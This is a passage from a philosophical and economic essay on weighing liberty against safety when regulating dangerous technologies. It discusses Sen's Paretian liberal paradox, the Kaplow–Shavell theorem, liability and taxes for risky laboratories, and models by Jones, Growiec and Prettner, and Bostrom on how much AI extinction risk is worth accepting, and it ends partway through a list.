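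Side constraints are hardest to accept when respecting them would lead to disaster. The standard example is whether to torture one innocent person if that is the only way to find a hidden nuclear bomb. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) finds only two plausible answers for people who believe in such constraints. Absolutists accept the disaster, as Kant did when he endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish". Threshold deontologists hold that we should respect constraints until the consequences become bad enough, and then decide by the consequences. They might forbid torturing one person to save two lives but allow it to save a thousand.

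Dworkin described rights as trumps, but he allowed that a government may override a right to prevent a catastrophe or to protect the rights of others. Nozick largely avoided the question of whether his constraints could be violated to prevent a catastrophe.

It is hard to say why the threshold for overriding a constraint should be a thousand lives instead of nine hundred. Oddly, if the threshold is 1,000 and 999 people are in danger, it might also seem permissible to endanger one more so that killing an innocent person to save them all would be allowed. Some philosophers use a sliding threshold, which is lower for lesser wrongs. This seems natural for technology, where inspecting a laboratory should need much less justification than imprisoning its staff. But a sliding threshold may give the same verdicts as a form of consequentialism that counts harms we do more heavily than harms we allow.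 The constraint would then be part of weighing harms, not an alternative to it.

Uncertainty makes a threshold harder to apply. Suppose that the threshold for detaining an innocent virologist is 1,000 lives, and that detaining her would reduce the chance of an outbreak that kills a million people by 1 in 100 million. In expectation this saves a hundredth of a life, far below the threshold. If only the size of the possible outbreak counted, almost any suspicion about a pathogen would justify detention. Officials must therefore estimate probabilities, as they would if they simply weighed harms against benefits. The threshold still matters, because someone who simply weighs the two might detain her to save two lives in expectation, and a threshold deontologist would not. Unless rights are absolute, then, their role when very large harms are possible is to set a demanding standard of proof for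 overriding them.

### Which comes first?

Some people think security should take priority because every other right depends on it. In *Basic Rights* (1980), the philosopher Henry Shue called a right basic if people cannot enjoy any other right without it. He argued that physical security is basic because nobody can fully enjoy a right to assemble, for example, if others can beat them for attending. Waldron examined the argument in 2009 and explained that it is awkward for anyone who thinks people should be braver and accept more danger for the sake of their rights, because such bravery would be self-defeating if rights were worth nothing without security.

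Waldron argues that a necessary condition need not have absolute priority, and also that it may not be worth supplying at all. He could not visit the moon without astronaut training, but he has no reason to start training because he isn't going to the moon. Likewise, a government that has abolished elections cannot defend its police by saying that voters need security. Shue's theory doesn't favour security over all liberty, since he also counted subsistence and some liberties, including freedom of movement, as basic. And if security is a basic right, the minority in the table has it as much as the majority does.

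Van der Vossen thinks that warrants, due process and habeas corpus (the right to have a court review one's detention) exist mainly to make people secure against the government, although they are usually called protections of liberty. He adds that we know of more abuses of government power than of attacks it prevented. That comparison is weak evidence, because governments keep many abuses and many prevented attacks secret. His main point is sound, and Waldron also worries that extra power makes people less secure against the state. But defenders of balancing can accept this point and still say we have to choose, because a warrant rule that protects people from the police may also delay the police in catching a poisoner.

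Sagar summarises a warning from the political theorist Richard Tuck that strong theories of rights can end up weakening civil liberties. When rights conflict, a government has to rank them, and it will find it hard not to put the right to life first. A utilitarian can treat safety as one interest among several and risk a little of it for a freer way of life. So if Tuck is right, refusing to balance safety against liberty may lose people more liberty than balancing them would.

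### Doing without the word "balance"

Macdonald (2009), in *The unbalanced imagery of anti-terrorism policy*, distinguishes the tradeoff thesis from the image of a pair of scales and argues that both are flawed. The distinction is useful because many criticisms of the image have no bearing on which policy to choose.

In *Security vs. Liberty*, Gross makes two criticisms of balancing. The first is that liberty and security are not comparable, either in general or between different people. The second, drawn from cognitive psychology, is that people making decisions in a violent crisis systematically tend to overvalue security and undervalue liberty. Sunstein describes two likely causes. People overestimate dangers they can easily picture, and they focus on the worst case without asking how probable it is.

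These criticisms are difficult to reconcile, because if freedom and safety can't be compared, it is hard to say that anyone has given one of them too little weight. Gross could answer that people in a crisis depart from their own calmer judgement, a claim that doesn't require a common unit for freedom and safety. But that is a reason to weigh the two more carefully, and Sunstein himself recommends more systematic cost-benefit analysis. Even if the two can't be compared, a government that has to allow or forbid private synthesizers will favour one over the other.

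Mark Neocleous criticizes the idea of balance on political grounds. He argues that it is a liberal myth that hides liberalism's central and constant concern with security, and that liberals therefore have no firm basis for resisting demands for more of it. He also rejects attempts to build a more radical politics of security, and wants critics to attack the concept itself. His argument may explain why liberals have conceded so much since 2001. But it doesn't help decide which laboratories should be allowed to handle smallpox, and a critic who refuses to discuss that decision in terms of safety will still affect how safe people are.

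Wittes thinks that one person's liberty and security nearly always rise and fall together, because people can do more when they are physically safe. In his view, the conflict is usually between one person's liberty and security and another's. Catching a serial rapist, for example, reduces his liberty and security but increases those of his potential victims. That choice is easy, but when the police have only a suspect, they must weigh the liberty and security of people they might wrongly accuse against those of possible victims.

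He also argues that some surveillance increases freedom. Parents may want a police officer at a playground because their children can't use it while drug dealers control it. Wittes calls places and systems like this platforms, and includes airports, the post and the internet. He thinks surveillance of a platform can make people freer if it meets four conditions:

- It covers everyone who uses the platform and doesn't target individuals.
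- Its purpose is to keep the platform usable, not to investigate crimes.
- It does not discriminate between groups.
- The intrusion is in proportion to the threat.

DNA screening meets the first condition, since suppliers check every order above a certain length. Whether it meets the second is less clear, because suppliers keep records for years and report flagged orders. More importantly, the comparison fails because the officer at the playground protects the same families he watches, whereas suppliers screen biologists' orders mainly to protect strangers. Screening therefore does little to make the biologists' own use of DNA synthesis safer. The strangers may well have the stronger claim, but someone still has to decide how much inconvenience and lost privacy the biologists should bear for them.

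## Can a society respect individual liberty and the Pareto principle at once?

People who disagree about how much biologists should bear for the sake of strangers might still agree that if everyone prefers one policy to another, society should rank the first higher. Economists call this the weak Pareto principle because it applies only when everyone has the same strict preference, whereas a Pareto improvement can leave some people indifferent. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen proved that even this modest rule can conflict with minimal personal liberty. His result is more surprising than the common complaint that a majority can vote to control someone's private life, because it involves no outvoted minority.

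### The prude, the lewd and the book

Sen considered methods that rank social outcomes on the basis of people's preferences. He wanted such a method to meet three conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the method works whatever preferences people happen to have.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one outcome to another, society ranks it higher.
- Minimal liberalism: at least two people are each "decisive" over at least one pair of outcomes, so that society ranks that pair as they do, whatever anyone else thinks. The two outcomes should differ only in something private, such as whether a person sleeps on her back or her belly.

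The ranking must also be free of cycles. If society ranks A above B, B above C and C above A, it has no best option. Sen proved that no method can satisfy all of these conditions.

Sen's example has two people, called the prude and the lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would rather read the book himself than let the lewd read it. The lewd would like to read it, but he would prefer that the prude read it.

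| | The prude's ranking | The lewd's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it |
| Middle | The prude reads it | The lewd reads it |
| Worst | The lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

The prude would rather not read the book, and whether he reads it is his own business, so society must rank "nobody reads it" above "the prude reads it". The lewd would rather read it than leave it unread, so for the same reason society must rank "the lewd reads it" above "nobody reads it". But both prefer the prude reading it to the lewd reading it, so by the Pareto principle society must rank "the prude reads it" above "the lewd reads it". These rankings form a cycle, so whichever outcome society picks, it ranks another one higher.

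The same conflict can arise without a shared book. Suppose one person is decisive between outcomes *w* and *x*, and another between *y* and *z*. Because the domain is unrestricted, the first person may rank the outcomes *z*, *w*, *x*, *y* from best to worst, the second may rank them *x*, *y*, *z*, *w*, and everyone else may prefer *z* to *w* and *x* to *y*. The first person's right then puts *w* above *x*, unanimity puts *x* above *y*, the second person's right puts *y* above *z*, and unanimity puts *z* above *w*, which completes a cycle. If the two pairs share one outcome, the conflict follows the pattern of the book example. If both people are decisive between the same two outcomes, their rights conflict whenever they rank those outcomes differently.

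Sen thought individual liberty should sometimes take priority over the Pareto principle. The prude and the lewd agree only because each cares more about what the other reads than about what he reads himself, and Sen doubted that society must act on such an agreement.

### A dangerous experiment

Suppose two virologists share a laboratory and have one sample of a pathogen, enough for a single experiment that might teach them something useful but might also start an outbreak. The cautious one would prefer that nobody run it, but she would rather run it herself than leave it to her reckless colleague. He wants the result and thinks she would keep better notes, so he ranks her running it first, himself second and nobody last.

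These rankings match those of the prude and the lewd, with an experiment in place of the book. If she may decide whether to run it, society ranks "nobody" above "she runs it". If he may decide whether to run it, society ranks "he runs it" above "nobody". Both prefer her running it to him running it, so by the Pareto principle society ranks "she runs it" above "he runs it", which completes the same cycle.

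This time, though, it is much less clear that both of them should have the right to decide. Sen's minimal liberalism is about choices that concern only the chooser, and an outbreak would spread beyond the laboratory. The classic statement of this distinction is the harm principle in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which holds that society may use power over people against their will only to prevent harm to others. A person's own good, "either physical or moral", is not a sufficient reason. The cautious virologist can appeal to this principle to stop her colleague, since she and many strangers might catch what he releases, whereas the prude can't use it to stop the lewd from reading.

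If the colleague has no right to run the experiment, the cycle disappears. Her right to refuse puts "nobody" above "she runs it", and unanimity puts "she runs it" above "he runs it", so nobody runs it. But the harm principle does not prove that this is the correct decision. Mill thought that a risk to others entitles society to consider interfering, but that society might still decide against it. For poisons, which people can use for murder or for innocent purposes, he opposed requiring a doctor's certificate in every case and suggested that sellers record who bought what and for what stated purpose. The American rules on DNA synthesis go further, because suppliers must screen orders as well as record them.

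The paradox returns if the experiment endangers only the person who performs it. Suppose it involves testing an unproven vaccine on oneself, in isolation, and the two virologists have the same rankings as before. Each decision now falls within Mill's protected sphere, and society again has no best option.

### Rights that people can trade

The philosopher Allan Gibbard replied in 1974 that people should be able to waive their rights. The prude could promise to read the book if the lewd promised not to. Both would prefer this to having the lewd read it, and neither would have lost a right against his will. The law professor Howard Chang defends this solution in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000), arguing that it would be paternalistic, and therefore not very liberal, to protect them from a bargain they both want.

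Sen had several answers. The lewd cannot easily check that the prude is really reading. Gibbard's rule also gives people's wishes about each other priority over their wishes about their own lives when the two conflict. And either the prude or the lewd might refuse to trade because he believes in minding his own business, even though the trade would make him happier. Chang replies to this last point that if someone declines the bargain after considering everything, including his principles, they no longer both prefer it. That seems right if the Pareto principle is about what people would choose. If it is about what would make them happy, as Sen sometimes meant, the conflict remains, but it is less obvious that society should override a person's choice for the sake of his happiness. Sen later agreed that people should generally be free to make such contracts, and said his question was whether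 they would want to.

In the laboratory, the trade would be that she runs the experiment and he doesn't. People often reason like this when they do something dangerous so that someone less careful won't. But he can offer this trade only because he is free to run the experiment, and the strangers who might fall ill, who would prefer that nobody run it, have no part in the bargain. A contract can therefore satisfy both virologists and still expose everyone else to a risk they didn't agree to.

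### Rights as limits and as permitted moves

Robert Nozick thought of rights as side constraints, not as rankings of outcomes. In his view, people fix some features of the world by exercising their rights, and society may then use the Pareto principle to choose among the remaining possibilities, "if there are any choices left to make!" Once the prude has put the book down and the lewd has picked it up, society has nothing left to decide, and no cycle arises because rights are not part of the social ranking.

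The economist Robert Sugden, and later Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura, used game theory to develop a similar idea. They describe a right as a set of moves a person may make, and the outcome depends on everyone's moves. Gaertner and his colleagues used an example about shirts to show how this differs from Sen's account. Suppose Ann wants to match Ben. She expects him to wear blue, wears blue herself, and finds him in white. She would have preferred both to wear white, which differs from the actual outcome only in the colour of her own shirt. By Sen's definition, society has failed to respect her preference in a private matter. Yet nobody stopped her from wearing white, so it is hard to see how anyone violated her rights.

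This is probably a better account of what lawyers and ordinary people mean by a right. It removes the contradiction, but people can still end up with one outcome when they would all prefer another. The lewd man reads the book, though both men would rather the prude read it.

The game's outcome depends on its rules. Suppose the colleague decides first whether to use the sample. If he leaves it, the cautious virologist will too, and nobody runs the experiment, which is his worst outcome. So he runs it, although both would have preferred her to. If she decides first, she runs the experiment herself because she knows that he will if she doesn't. If the laboratory requires both signatures, she refuses to sign and nobody runs it. The strangers would vote for the two-signature rule. Most disputes about dangerous technologies concern which moves to allow, so we can describe them clearly by treating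 rights as permitted moves, but we still need some other reason to prefer one set of rules.

Philip Pettit's conception of freedom as non-domination also runs into the paradox. In *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* (2004), Christian List formalizes this conception and finds that it closely resembles Sen's minimal liberalism. One standard way to avoid the paradox is to assume that people won't have the preferences that cause it, for example because at least one person involved always respects the choices of others. List argues that Pettit can't easily use this solution. That is unsurprising, since someone whose freedom depends on other people not wanting to interfere is in much the same position as the slave with a kindly master.

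### Giving weight to something besides welfare

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, professors at Harvard Law School, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from conflicts of this kind. They are welfarists, who think a policy's merit depends only on how well off it makes each person. Welfarists may care how welfare is distributed, but they give no separate weight to rights, liberty or what people deserve. In 2001 Kaplow and Shavell published a theorem that anyone who gives these things separate weight must sometimes recommend a policy when everyone prefers an alternative.

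*Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle* (Kaplow and Shavell, 2000) explains in ordinary language the proof, which is easy to adapt to liberty. Suppose a country of ten people is choosing between a law that leaves people free to own DNA synthesizers and one that bans private ownership. Each person's welfare, including any pleasure they take in being free, would be 100 under either law, because the ban's protection from outbreaks would make up for what they lose from it. A planner who values liberty for its own sake adds 50 points to the total for the first law, and so prefers it by 1,050 to 1,000.

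Now suppose the ban becomes slightly cheaper to run, and each person gains 1 point of welfare from the saving. The ban's score rises to 1,010. The planner still chooses the free law, although all ten people would be better off under the ban.

The general argument has the same form. Suppose each person is as well off in situation *F* as in situation *R*, but the planner's score *W* is higher for *F*. Let *R*(*e*) be *R* with an extra amount *e* of some good for each person. Assume that *W* is continuous, which means that a tiny increase in the good cannot make the score jump. Then the score of *R*(*e*) approaches the score of *R* as *e* shrinks towards zero. For a small enough *e*, *W* is therefore still higher for *F*, even though everyone prefers *R*(*e*).

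The same result follows if the planner gives the 50 points to safety instead. If officials value a lower death rate beyond what it contributes to anyone's welfare, they will sometimes impose a restriction that every citizen would pay to remove. Anyone who cites the theorem against defenders of liberty therefore has to stop counting safety separately from welfare too.

Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003) accepted the theorem for a single society with a given set of preferences. They objected that welfarism, as many theorists define it, also requires every society to use the same method of ranking, which takes further assumptions to prove. Kaplow and Shavell (2004), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, agreed but thought the objection irrelevant, because people who believe that punishments should fit crimes believe it about decisions within their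 own society.

Sen gave a better reason to resist welfarism. He imagined two ways a poor person might gain at a rich person's expense. In one, the government redistributes some wealth, and in the other, it lets the poor person torture the rich one for pleasure. If everyone's welfare is the same in both cases, a welfarist has to call them equally good. The same problem arises for security measures. If most citizens enjoyed knowing the police were raiding a minority they disliked, a welfarist would have to count their enjoyment in favour of the raids.

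Chang would exclude such "external" preferences, roughly those about how other people should live or fare. Kaplow and Shavell reply that love for one's children is also a preference about other people, and they ask who would decide which preferences to ignore. That is a good question, but it is not a reason to count the torturer's pleasure. Kaplow and Shavell also think welfarists can explain most of our attachment to fairness, since people care about being treated fairly and rules of fairness are often useful guides to what promotes welfare.

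### Chang's reply to the theorem

Chang accepts the proof but rejects its assumptions. He treats fairness as a right that people can waive, as Gibbard did with liberty. Society starts from the fairest option, by whatever standard of fairness it holds. If there are options that everyone prefers to that one, it moves to the fairest of them. It repeats this until no option is left that everyone prefers to the current one. In the example of the ten people, the planner starts from the free law and adopts the cheaper ban because all ten prefer it. If even one had preferred the free law, the planner would have kept it.

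This method never makes everyone worse off, and it still gives liberty weight when people disagree. It violates continuity because a penny for one person can make a preference unanimous and so change the decision. Kaplow and Shavell find this hard to take seriously. They object that, on Chang's view, saving each person a billionth of a cent could outweigh any amount of unfairness. Chang (2000), in *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian*, answers that it could do so only if everyone agreed, including the people the policy treats unfairly. This is a good answer for liberties, because if a biologist would really rather have the penny than the right to own a synthesizer, it is not clear on whose behalf anyone else should insist on that right.

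Another odd feature of Chang's method is that how society ranks two options can depend on whether a third is available, even if nobody would choose the third. Suppose *Lady Chatterley's Lover* exists only in a language the lewd can't read. Then only the prude can read it, and he is free not to. If the lewd finds a dictionary, the prude will agree to read the book so that the lewd won't, and society now ranks "the prude reads it" above "nobody reads it". Kaplow and Shavell call this kind of dependence absurd. They think that once someone has considered every case and decided that one regime is morally better than another, it should stay better whatever other options are available. But the dictionary gives the lewd a credible threat, and if we let people bargain with their rights, it matters what they can threaten to do.

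Kaplow and Shavell also have a simpler argument that does not require continuity. If everyone is in exactly the same position, a law that produces less total welfare must leave each person with less. Chang replies that in such a case everyone would waive the fair outcome, and that real people are not in the same position. Biologists, for example, are not in the same position as the strangers they might infect.

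### Unanimity and real restrictions

Neither theorem is specifically about safety. Sen's proof applies to choices about books and shirts, and Kaplow and Shavell's applies to any value that is given weight alongside welfare. So neither can show that a safer country has to be less free. The frontier between safety and freedom depends on facts about particular controls, which the proofs leave out. A country could face Sen's paradox over some private matter and still be far inside that frontier.

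Sen's theorem implies that people who want to guarantee certain liberties regardless of what anyone prefers have to accept that someone may occasionally exercise one with a result nobody likes, unless the people concerned can negotiate a different outcome. Accepting this may be reasonable, because officials can be wrong about what everyone wants, or pretend to know it, and a right that lapsed whenever they declared the public unanimous would protect very little.

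Liberty and the Pareto principle would also rarely conflict in practice, because restrictions on technology almost never have unanimous support. A firm that sells unscreened DNA synthesizers opposes a rule against them, and so does a virologist who wants to use one. Chang thinks at least one person will object to almost any departure from a reasonable standard of fairness. Kaplow and Shavell consider this irrelevant, since their theorem is about which principles a person can consistently hold. They are right that a principle can be inconsistent with the Pareto principle even if the conflict never comes up. But the Pareto principle doesn't help an official decide whether to license a DNA synthesizer when some people want the licence and others don't.

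Waivers are most useful for risks that people take with their own lives. A volunteer can agree to test a vaccine, and a laboratory's staff can agree to rules stricter than the law requires. But nobody can get consent from all the millions of people an escaped pathogen might reach, since many would refuse and some aren't born yet. A society that required their unanimous consent would have to forbid nearly all research on such pathogens, including research that would have saved many of them. Without that requirement, someone has to judge whether the benefits to some people justify the risk to others.

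## Can economics say how much control a catastrophic risk justifies?

Economists usually judge how much to control a risky activity by adding up its costs and benefits to everyone. Their standard reason for controlling a dangerous technology is externalities, since people take too much risk when others bear some of the harm. How much control is enough depends on how likely the catastrophe is, what the lost lives are worth, and what people give up to prevent it.

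### Taxes, liability and bans

Suppose a laboratory with assets of $50 million studies a dangerous pathogen. Each year it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an outbreak that does $10 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $10 million a year. Better air filters would cost $1 million a year and halve the chance of an outbreak. The filters would prevent $5 million of expected harm a year, so they are well worth buying, but nearly all of that benefit would go to people outside the laboratory.

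Legal liability would lead the laboratory to buy the filters only if it could pay for all the harm it caused. An accident would cause $10 billion of harm, but the laboratory can lose at most $50 million. The filters therefore save it only $25,000 a year in expected damages, and it won't buy them. Steven Shavell analysed this in the 1980s as the "judgment-proof problem". Compulsory insurance helps, because an insurer with more to lose could insist on filters. Still, no insurer could pay for a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity, and no court could award damages after human extinction.

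A tax can work where liability fails, because the laboratory pays it before anything goes wrong. If the tax equals the expected harm, the laboratory owes $10 million a year without the filters and $5 million with them, so it buys them. But officials have to estimate the chance of an outbreak at each laboratory. A ban requires only the cruder judgement that the activity does more harm than good, but it stops careful laboratories too. It also takes away more freedom than a tax, because a taxed laboratory can carry on if it values the research enough or is rich enough.

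Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, compared ways to regulate a technology that can spread through every sector of the economy, as AI can. They found that a separate tax for each sector could produce the best pattern of adoption, but a single rate generally could not, because the most harmful uses may also be among the most profitable. AI-generated disinformation, for example, might be disastrous for democracy and lucrative for social media companies. If officials can't tax sectors separately, temporarily banning the technology in the most dangerous ones can still help.

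The argument from externalities needs a small change for technologies that could kill everyone, because the people who build them would bear some of the harm by dying too. But each builder counts only their own life, or a few lives. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, concludes that selfish people who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity as a whole should.

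### What a small risk of death is worth

Economists compare a risk of death with the cost of reducing it by using the value of a statistical life, which is the total a group of people would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Economists estimate it from surveys and from the extra wages that people demand for dangerous work.

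*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates how much it is worth spending to reduce the chance that AI kills everyone. American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than a year's GDP per person, about $85,000, but it can be reasonable because it would protect the rest of someone's life, perhaps 40 years. Spread over the 10 to 20 years in which the danger might arise, it comes to between 5 and 10 percent of income a year.

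This calculation assumes that the money removes the whole risk. It also assumes that someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk would pay a hundred times as much to avoid a risk a hundred times as large, even if they don't have the money. Jones built a model in which spending has diminishing returns and people value their remaining money more as they give it up. In his main case, the risk is 1 percent over ten years, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a total of one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. The best share falls to 8.3 percent if the initial risk is only 0.5 percent, and rises to 29.5 percent if people also care about one future generation as large as the present one.

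Because Jones didn't claim to know the right inputs, he ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 percent. It was at least 1 percent in about two thirds of the runs and zero in the other third, mostly those in which the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. For example, with a risk of 0.1 percent and his other main assumptions, the best amount to spend is zero.

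The average is the mean of the right budgets for 10 million imagined worlds. A government faces a different problem because it doesn't know which of those worlds it lives in and must choose one budget for all of them. The average also depends on the ranges. When Jones raised the upper limit on the initial risk from 2 percent to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP.

He supports the result by comparing AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. Jones concedes that the pandemic was short and that there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount. An earlier model he built with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow implied that people would have paid 28 percent of GDP to avoid a risk of 0.44 percent. The response to the pandemic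 may therefore be weak evidence of what people should do about AI, but it shows that they will bear large costs to avoid a risk of this size.

Jones's model is about spending, so none of this is yet an argument for control. Someone could accept his figure of 15.8 percent and still oppose every licence and ban.

### How much risk is growth worth?

In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones imagined an AI that makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. He asked how long people should keep using it.

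The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Jones writes a person's welfare in a year as *u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where *c* is the person's consumption and *ū* is a constant that makes living better than dying, which counts as zero. The higher γ is, the faster extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, the formula becomes *ū* + log *c*. When γ is above 1, welfare can never exceed *ū*, however rich people become.

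People should use the AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk of extinction. Here that is 10 percent divided by 1 percent, or ten. Americans now value a year of life at about six years of consumption. If γ is 1, a year of life is worth 6 + log *c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. This reaches ten when people are 55 times richer, which takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of about one in three. If γ is 2, a year of life is worth 7*c* − 1. This reaches ten when people are only 57 percent richer, which takes four and a half years and carries a total risk of 4 percent.

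If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the target falls from ten to five. People have already passed five, so they should never start. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up" and chose them to show how much the answer depends on them.

He also worked out the largest one-off chance of extinction that people should accept in return for various benefits. The column for infinite consumption represents a "singularity", in which AI immediately makes people infinitely rich.

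| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption | Growth of 10% a year, and death rates halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because people who already have plenty gain little from more. Longer lives justify a much larger risk. A technology that halves the ordinary death rate gives people more years of life, which is also what it puts at risk, and those years don't lose their value as people get richer.

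Most economists think γ is above 1, and evidence from how people save and insure themselves supports this. But Jones also finds it "unappealing" that when γ is 1 or less, people should accept any risk short of certain extinction for infinite consumption, and he counts this in favour of higher values. That is a reasonable way to choose a formula, but the formula then can't serve as independent evidence that we should be cautious.

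Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, used a similar formula and reached a far more cautious result. They assumed that AI takes over the economy's main decisions and either kills everyone at once or makes the economy grow by 30 percent a year. With a discount rate of 3 percent, people should accept a 45 percent chance of extinction if γ is 1, but only a 0.28 percent chance if γ is 1.5 and about a 1 in 90,000 chance if γ is 2.

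Jones's limit for γ = 2 was several percent, so something other than γ must explain the difference. In Growiec and Prettner's formula, a life has no value when consumption is at the bare minimum for survival. The formula gives their results only if people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, which implies that a person could survive on about a dollar a year. With γ at 1.5, a year of life is then worth more than 400 years of consumption, whereas Jones values it at six. Using his value in their calculation raises the acceptable risk from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent. The 0.28 percent limit is therefore not good evidence for their warning that the world spends too little on AI safety, though the warning may well be right.

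They also calculate that, even when γ is 1, people would give up 87.5 percent of their consumption forever to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. This too is less dramatic than it sounds, because when consumption grows by 30 percent a year, losing seven eighths of it sets a person back only about seven years.

Two of their caveats matter more for policy. First, economists estimate γ from choices about money, and nobody knows whether it also describes how humanity should treat its own extinction. Second, the decision to build such an AI may fall to a few company heads or political leaders who fear the risk much less than most people do. In Pettit's terms, those few would dominate everyone else even if their gamble succeeded.

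### The deaths that waiting causes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks most discussions of AI risk leave out the people who will die while the world waits for superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building one to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom expects a safe superintelligence to cure most of what kills them.

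His simplest calculation considers only people who are alive now. Suppose they can expect to live another 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it increases life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97 percent. If it would add only 20 years, the limit is 33 percent.

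The world could also launch it later, when it might be safer. Suppose the risk is now 20 percent and safety research removes a tenth of what remains each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by about 2 percentage points. But about one person in 40 dies during that year, and four fifths of them would have survived a launch, so waiting deprives about 2 percent of the population of their chance of a long life. The two effects nearly cancel, and the best delay is only eight months. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the best delay is 9.4 years.

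Like Jones's results, these depend heavily on assumptions about value. According to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, if the risk is 50 percent and research can't reduce it, people who value all future years equally should launch at once. Those who discount future years by 3 percent a year should never launch unless life afterwards is also much better. In Bostrom's more detailed models, it is often best to move quickly until the system exists and then pause for some months or a few years, because researchers can learn most from testing the system itself. The length of the pause should depend on the test results.

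Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent. Bostrom anticipated this sort of criticism, saying that no particular policy follows from his models. They leave out future generations, whose interests could justify a far longer delay. They also average over people who want different things. The old and the sick have the most to gain from an early launch, while a healthy child could wait for decades, and an average doesn't justify making the child take the risk for their sake.

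Bostrom also lists ways a pause could go wrong. One is that governments build a strong system of control to enforce it, and the world becomes more totalitarian. This is the main drawback of control for anyone who cares about freedom, and none of his equations include it.

### The value of finding out first

Waiting may be worthwhile even when a technology will probably do more good than harm, if people will learn more about it in the meantime and couldn't undo a mistake. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open its option value. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave a classic account of it in 1974, using the example of building on wild land.

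Suppose a technology would bring benefits worth 10 in its first year and 90 after that. There is a 20 percent chance that it is harmful, in which case it brings no later benefits and does 100 of damage that nobody can stop. Everyone will know in a year whether it is harmful. Adopting it now has an expected value of 10 + (0.8 × 90) − (0.2 × 100), or 62. Waiting a year has an expected value of 0.8 × 90, or 72, because people will then adopt it only if it is safe. So they should wait, although adopting it now is much better than never adopting it.

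Now suppose the technology improves faster, so that both the later benefits and the possible damage double. Adopting it now is worth 114 and waiting is worth 144. The advantage of waiting grows from 10 to 30 because waiting a year still gives up only the first year's benefit, while the possible damage is twice as large.

Acemoglu and Lensman proved a more general version of this result. In their model, a disaster may or may not be coming, and people grow more confident that none is coming with each year that passes without one. If a disaster comes, some sectors that have adopted the technology can't stop using it. The best policy is to adopt the technology first where it could do the least harm, then spread it slowly, speeding up only when a disaster seems unlikely. If the possible damage is large and increases with the technology's power, faster growth in that power eventually makes slower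 adoption better. This holds even for a planner who is not averse to risk.

The result depends on people learning as much about a technology's dangers while they wait as they would if they adopted it. Acemoglu and Lensman think this is reasonable, since people can discover many misuses before a technology is widespread. If people could learn about the danger only by using the technology, they would learn nothing under a ban. Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner also find that slower growth can increase the total risk of catastrophe, so waiting could itself be dangerous.

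Control can be irreversible too. A government that builds a system to monitor every laboratory may find it hard to dismantle, so waiting until the danger is clearer also has option value. Acemoglu and Lensman's model omits this problem because its planner can lift a restriction as soon as she wants to.

### When nobody knows the probability

All these calculations need a probability, and for new technologies nobody has a reliable one. Even experts with good theories can be badly wrong. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Its designers expected 6 megatons and got 15, and the fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation.

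The precautionary principle is meant for such cases. Under the weak version in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Few people would disagree, but this version doesn't specify which measures to take. A strong version forbids an activity that might cause serious harm until its supporters show that it is safe.

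Cass Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids everything, including precaution. If a government allows private laboratories to work on viruses, one of them might start a pandemic. If it forbids the work, people might die in a natural pandemic because nobody has developed the vaccine. Nobody can prove that either policy is safe, so the principle rules out both. Sunstein thinks people fail to notice this because they look only at the risks that frighten them. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI policy, gives the example of nuclear power, where strict early regulation arguably deprived the world of a great deal of cheap, clean energy.

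His objection works against the strong version, but not against every narrower one. The philosopher Daniel Steel requires that a precaution pass the same test as the activity it restricts. If a threat is serious enough to justify a ban, the ban must not create a threat that is equally serious and equally well supported. Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, limits the principle to situations in which we should choose the option with the least bad worst outcome. They must meet three conditions, which he takes from John Rawls:

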